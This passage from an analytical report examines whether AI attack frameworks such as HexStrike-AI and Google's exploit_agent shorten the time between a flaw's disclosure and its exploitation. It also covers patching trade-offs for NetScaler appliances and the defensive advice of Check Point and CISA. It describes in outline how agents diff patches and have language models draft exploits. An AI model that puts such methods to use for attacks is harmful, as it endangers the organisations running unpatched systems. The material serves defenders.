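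The operator got in through management pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login factor. AWS saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws, but CyberInsider reports that the server held scripts tied to a 2019 FortiGate flaw, which the operator probably used to decrypt passwords in settings already stolen. The operator's attempts to exploit software flaws inside victims' networks mostly failed because the systems were patched, the necessary ports were closed or the flaw did not apply. The flaws AWS named have CVE numbers from 2019, 2023 and 2024. AWS found that the operator could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed, and moved on to easier targets.

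The campaign supports part of Check Point's warning, because a weak attacker with AI tools reached a number of victims that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. It is weak evidence that exploiting difficult flaws had come to require far less skill. This operator had used HexStrike-AI, had access to commercial language models and spent weeks on the work, but still struggled with flaws that had been public for more than a year.

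None of the three cases shows someone using HexStrike-AI to exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours or days. By December 2026, investigators had tied other frameworks to intrusions more firmly. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as key tools in attackers' operations. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reported that Microsoft had linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder in that case placed webshells on three servers within 13 minutes.

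## Whether AI agents speed up exploitation, and how fast to patch

Check Point's prediction that the window before mass exploitation would shrink was about attackers in general, so it could be right even if nobody ever used HexStrike-AI against a Citrix appliance. Testing it requires data on many flaws over several years, which security companies usually summarise as the time to exploit.

### How companies measure time to exploit

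Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation. Some analysts count from the release of the patch instead, which often comes on the same day as disclosure. The figure is negative for a zero-day because the attack came before disclosure. The best-known series is from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, collects Mandiant's figures.

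| Period | Mandiant's time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The negative figures reflect the weight of zero-days in the sample, which can lower the average even when attackers exploit n-days no faster. In an invented example, attackers exploit three zero-days 30, 20 and 10 days before their patches and two n-days 5 and 60 days after theirs, so the average is one day after the patch. Adding another zero-day, exploited 60 days before its patch, lowers the average to about −9 days, although the n-day figures haven't changed. An owner deciding how fast to patch needs the n-day figures, because patching faster can't stop an attack that happens before the patch is available.

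Sources that cite Mandiant's figure also disagree about whether it is a median or an average. *The find-fix asymmetry* treats it as a median, while CybelAngel's *Time to Exploit Has Collapsed to 5 Days* calls the 2023 figure an average, based on 138 exploited flaws. The two can differ widely, as in the invented example, where the first five flaws have an average of +1 day and a median of −10 days.

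Exploitation data include only the attacks that somebody detects. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts cover the exploitation it tracks and may miss some. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that the security company VulnCheck set up after new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, received CVE numbers on 8 November. The first attacks arrived the next day, but by 4 December CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws still listed none in OpenEMR. An analyst using VulnCheck's data would record a time to exploit of about a day, while one using CISA's catalogue would record nothing. More decoys can therefore make exploitation look faster even if attackers have not changed.

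The average time-to-exploit includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026, reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), also covers only exploited flaws. If both percentages applied to the same set of flaws, attackers would exploit about seven in every thousand within a week of disclosure.

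### Did the decline begin before AI agents?

Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. Only the last step, from −1 to −7 days, came in 2025, the year HexStrike-AI appeared. That step is about 9% of the total decline, and agents may not have caused any of it, because better detection of zero-days would also lower the figure.

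Zero-day counts show no surge in that period either. SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) lists 84 exploited zero-days in 2021, 80 in 2022, 98 in 2023, 76 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. However, VulnCheck found that of the 884 flaws it recorded as exploited in 2025, attackers had used nearly a third on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024. Its figures do not show which tools the attackers used.

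The 2026 data, by contrast, show the kind of growth in n-day exploitation that Check Point had predicted. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main numbers from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, which leaves about seven n-days a month, up from 2.5.

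Google suggested that AI tools for analysing patches and published exploit code may have helped. Another possible explanation is that attackers had far more n-days to choose from, because the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. A count of exploited flaws does not measure how quickly attackers exploited each one. No published series separates attacks that involved agents from the rest, so any percentage given for the agents' share in 2026 would be a guess.

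AI has also made the appearance of public exploit code, a common warning sign, less reliable. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws. The most common reason its researchers reject a code repository is that it contains no exploit. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

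### The direct evidence from 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a framework it called exploit_agent, which matches Check Point's warning more closely than anything investigators have tied to HexStrike-AI. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to find out what the patch fixed. Language models then draft an exploit for the older version, and the framework runs it automatically. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets.

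Google found the framework on an exposed server that also held data from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells. Google inferred from the data that the operators were mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and from comments in the code that they spoke Russian. It did not name a group or a state.

A person still sets up the system, although Google stated that no human was in the loop. One of the Russian comments contains instructions for entering the language models' access keys. The automation covers the steps between a patch and an attack. Neither Riley nor Otto reports how long those steps took, how many of the exploits worked or how many victims the operator reached through them. Some of the stolen data could have come from guessed passwords rather than exploits.

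The method would also be harder to apply to NetScaler. Company appliances usually run compiled software, which takes more work to compare than the readable source code available for many web applications. exploit_agent therefore makes the 2025 Russian forum claim more plausible in principle but does not confirm it.

Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably relied on exploits built with language models.

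It is not unusual for attackers to exploit a flaw within four days of its disclosure, even without any known use of AI-written exploits. Mascellino describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. An AI agent had found the flaw, but Google did not report that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

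In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that got past the second login step of a popular open-source administration tool, and it required a valid password. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped them.

Google inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook style, many explanatory notes and invented severity score. It had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The script's features are good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also argued that the flaw was a logic error, a type that language models are good at spotting. Whether or not a model found it, the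 flaw was a zero-day, so the case does not show how fast attackers can work after a disclosure.

Models have meanwhile become more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model focused on cybersecurity, as Otto notes. By May, according to SafeBreach, Anthropic had acknowledged that its benchmarks could no longer measure the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. Stronger models do not necessarily lead to faster attacks. In July, before Google had found exploit_agent, VulnCheck's view was that AI still helped research more than attacks, and Poireault (2026) reports the supporting figure in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

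### What a faster attacker gains: the NetScaler counts

The Shadowserver Foundation's counts allow a rough calculation of how much speed is worth. As Toulas reported, nearly 8,000 appliances were still open to CVE-2025-7775 on 2 September 2025, down from 28,000 the previous week. Assume that the two counts are seven days apart, that the first describes the moment of disclosure, and that owners patched at a constant rate. The number still open after *t* days is then

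28,000 × (8,000 / 28,000)^(*t*/7)

and it halves every 3.9 days. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for owners who patch twice as fast. All the figures are an illustration, not measurements.

| Time after disclosure | Appliances still open | If owners patched twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 27,970 | 27,930 |
| 12 hours | 25,600 | 23,400 |
| 3 days | 16,400 | 9,600 |
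| 7 days | 8,000 | 2,300 |
| 14 days | 2,300 | 190 |

An attacker who is ready after 12 hours finds about three times as many targets as one who needs a week. Cutting the preparation time from 12 hours to ten minutes adds only another 9%. So even if Check Point's headline figure of ten minutes were accurate, it would matter much less than attackers in general needing hours instead of weeks.

In the last column, patching twice as fast removes 71% of the targets of an attacker who needs a week, but only 9% of the targets of one who needs 12 hours. Against the fastest attackers, owners need protection that works before they patch.

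This calculation rests on generous assumptions. Toulas gives no exact date for the first count. If it was only five days before the second, the number of unpatched appliances halved every 2.8 days, and about 24,700 remained after 12 hours. Owners probably did not patch at a constant rate, since attentive ones act first and neglected machines can stay unpatched for years. The calculation also ignores appliances whose configuration made them safe and attacks before the disclosure.

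NetScaler owners also patched unusually quickly. The figure in the title of Sultan (2026), *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which also found that repairs were taking longer. *The find-fix asymmetry* reports that serious flaws in web applications usually take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair. At that pace, even a slow attacker without AI has plenty of time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

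### Patch at once, restrict access or look for intruders

An emergency patch can break the system it protects. On a NetScaler appliance, that may cut off every employee who works remotely. Testing the patch first lowers this risk but leaves the flaw open for longer. Patching at once is the better choice when

(added chance of a break-in during testing) × (cost of a break-in) > (chance of an outage that testing would prevent) × (cost of an outage).

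Suppose an untested patch has an 8% chance of causing an outage that testing would prevent, and a break-in would cost 50 times as much as an outage. Patching immediately is then better if the delay for testing would add more than 0.16 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. Few owners of an internet-facing appliance could be confident that the added risk is smaller than that while attackers are using the flaw. For an internal system with a flaw that nobody is known to exploit, the delay may well add less, and the owner can reasonably test the patch first.

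US federal policy now draws a similar distinction. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. The shortest deadline is three days. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them, and urged other organisations to adopt similar policies.

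CVE-2025-7775 clearly meets three of the four criteria. The fourth, automation, is less certain because exploits for memory flaws often fail. In the illustration above, about 16,400 appliances were still vulnerable after three days, so most NetScaler owners would have missed the deadline. Patching at the deadline would still be too late against an attacker who needs 12 hours.

Restricting access can cover that gap, but how well it works depends on the flaw. Blocking internet access to the management interface removes most of the danger from CVE-2025-8424 with little disruption. CVE-2025-7775 affects functions that remote users need, so blocking access to those functions amounts to a planned outage. A company might accept an outage overnight, or allow only known IP addresses for a day while it tests the patch.

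Neither step removes an intruder who is already on the appliance. An owner who patched CVE-2025-7775 within an hour of its disclosure could still have had a webshell there from an earlier attack. When Citrix fixed two more exploited NetScaler zero-days in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to check their systems for compromise before patching. In a post that Mascellino quotes, he wrote that patching alone "may not eradicate the threat actor from your environment".

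Carmakal's order of work delays the patch. The usual reason to accept the delay is that an upgrade can destroy traces of an intrusion. To limit the delay, an owner can take the appliance off the internet, copy its disk and memory, and then install the patch. The appliance can then return to service while specialists study the copy, unless they find signs of a break-in.

### How Check Point's advice compares with CISA's

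Check Point told owners of affected Citrix systems to patch immediately, strengthen logins, restrict access and hunt for webshells. This advice covers all three of the defender's choices and would have been sound even if HexStrike-AI had never existed. Its five other recommendations, on AI-driven attacks in general, vary in quality.

Shortening patch cycles has the best support. Check Point recommended automated testing and installation of patches, which reduces delay and the risk of an outage. Its premise that time to exploit is "measured in hours" is true of some flaws, such as those in OpenEMR, but most flaws are never attacked. A company that rushed every patch would accept many outages for little benefit, so it should combine faster patching with a ranking like CISA's.

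"Resilience engineering" means assuming that an intruder will get in and limiting the damage by dividing the network, restricting permissions and preparing for recovery. It is the only one of the five that helps equally against zero-days, n-days and stolen passwords, and its usefulness does not depend on how fast the attacker was.

Check Point calls for adaptive detection because, it says, fixed rules will not suffice. That is plausible for new exploits, but HexStrike-AI launches ordinary tools that existing rules can often recognise. Google also found that frameworks running without supervision are noisy, which for now makes them easier to detect.

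Check Point's recommendation to deploy AI that responds autonomously has the weakest support, and the company sells such products. An automatic response can stop an intruder within seconds, but it can also shut down a healthy system, and the same risk of an outage makes owners hesitate to patch. Check Point offered no evidence on how often either happens.

Monitoring criminal forums would have done little to help NetScaler owners, because Citrix's warning was free and came before the discussions Check Point saw. Forum monitoring may suit a large organisation that wants to know whether someone is selling access to its network, but a small company should first make sure it reads vendors' bulletins.

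CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, names HexStrike alongside ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI as frameworks that attackers have used. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. This is stronger evidence of use than forum posts, because CISA worked on the incidents itself. But it did not say which framework appeared in which incident or whether any incident involved a newly disclosed flaw. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

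CISA judges that the frameworks let attackers work faster, attack more targets and try a wider variety of routes, while using the same techniques against the same flaws. It therefore recommends familiar defences. Organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, patch the most dangerous flaws first, and remove or shield whatever they cannot patch promptly. They should also require phishing-resistant logins, divide their networks and limit permissions. The FortiGate campaign, which relied on exposed management pages and weak passwords, supports these priorities.

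CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and keeping logs on a separate system where an intruder cannot alter them. It also suggests a more cautious way to respond quickly than Check Point's autonomous systems. It advises organisations to decide in advance who may isolate a system, and to test and approve those actions before an incident. It also advises having staff practise collecting disk images and memory, so that they can preserve evidence quickly when an urgent patch is waiting.
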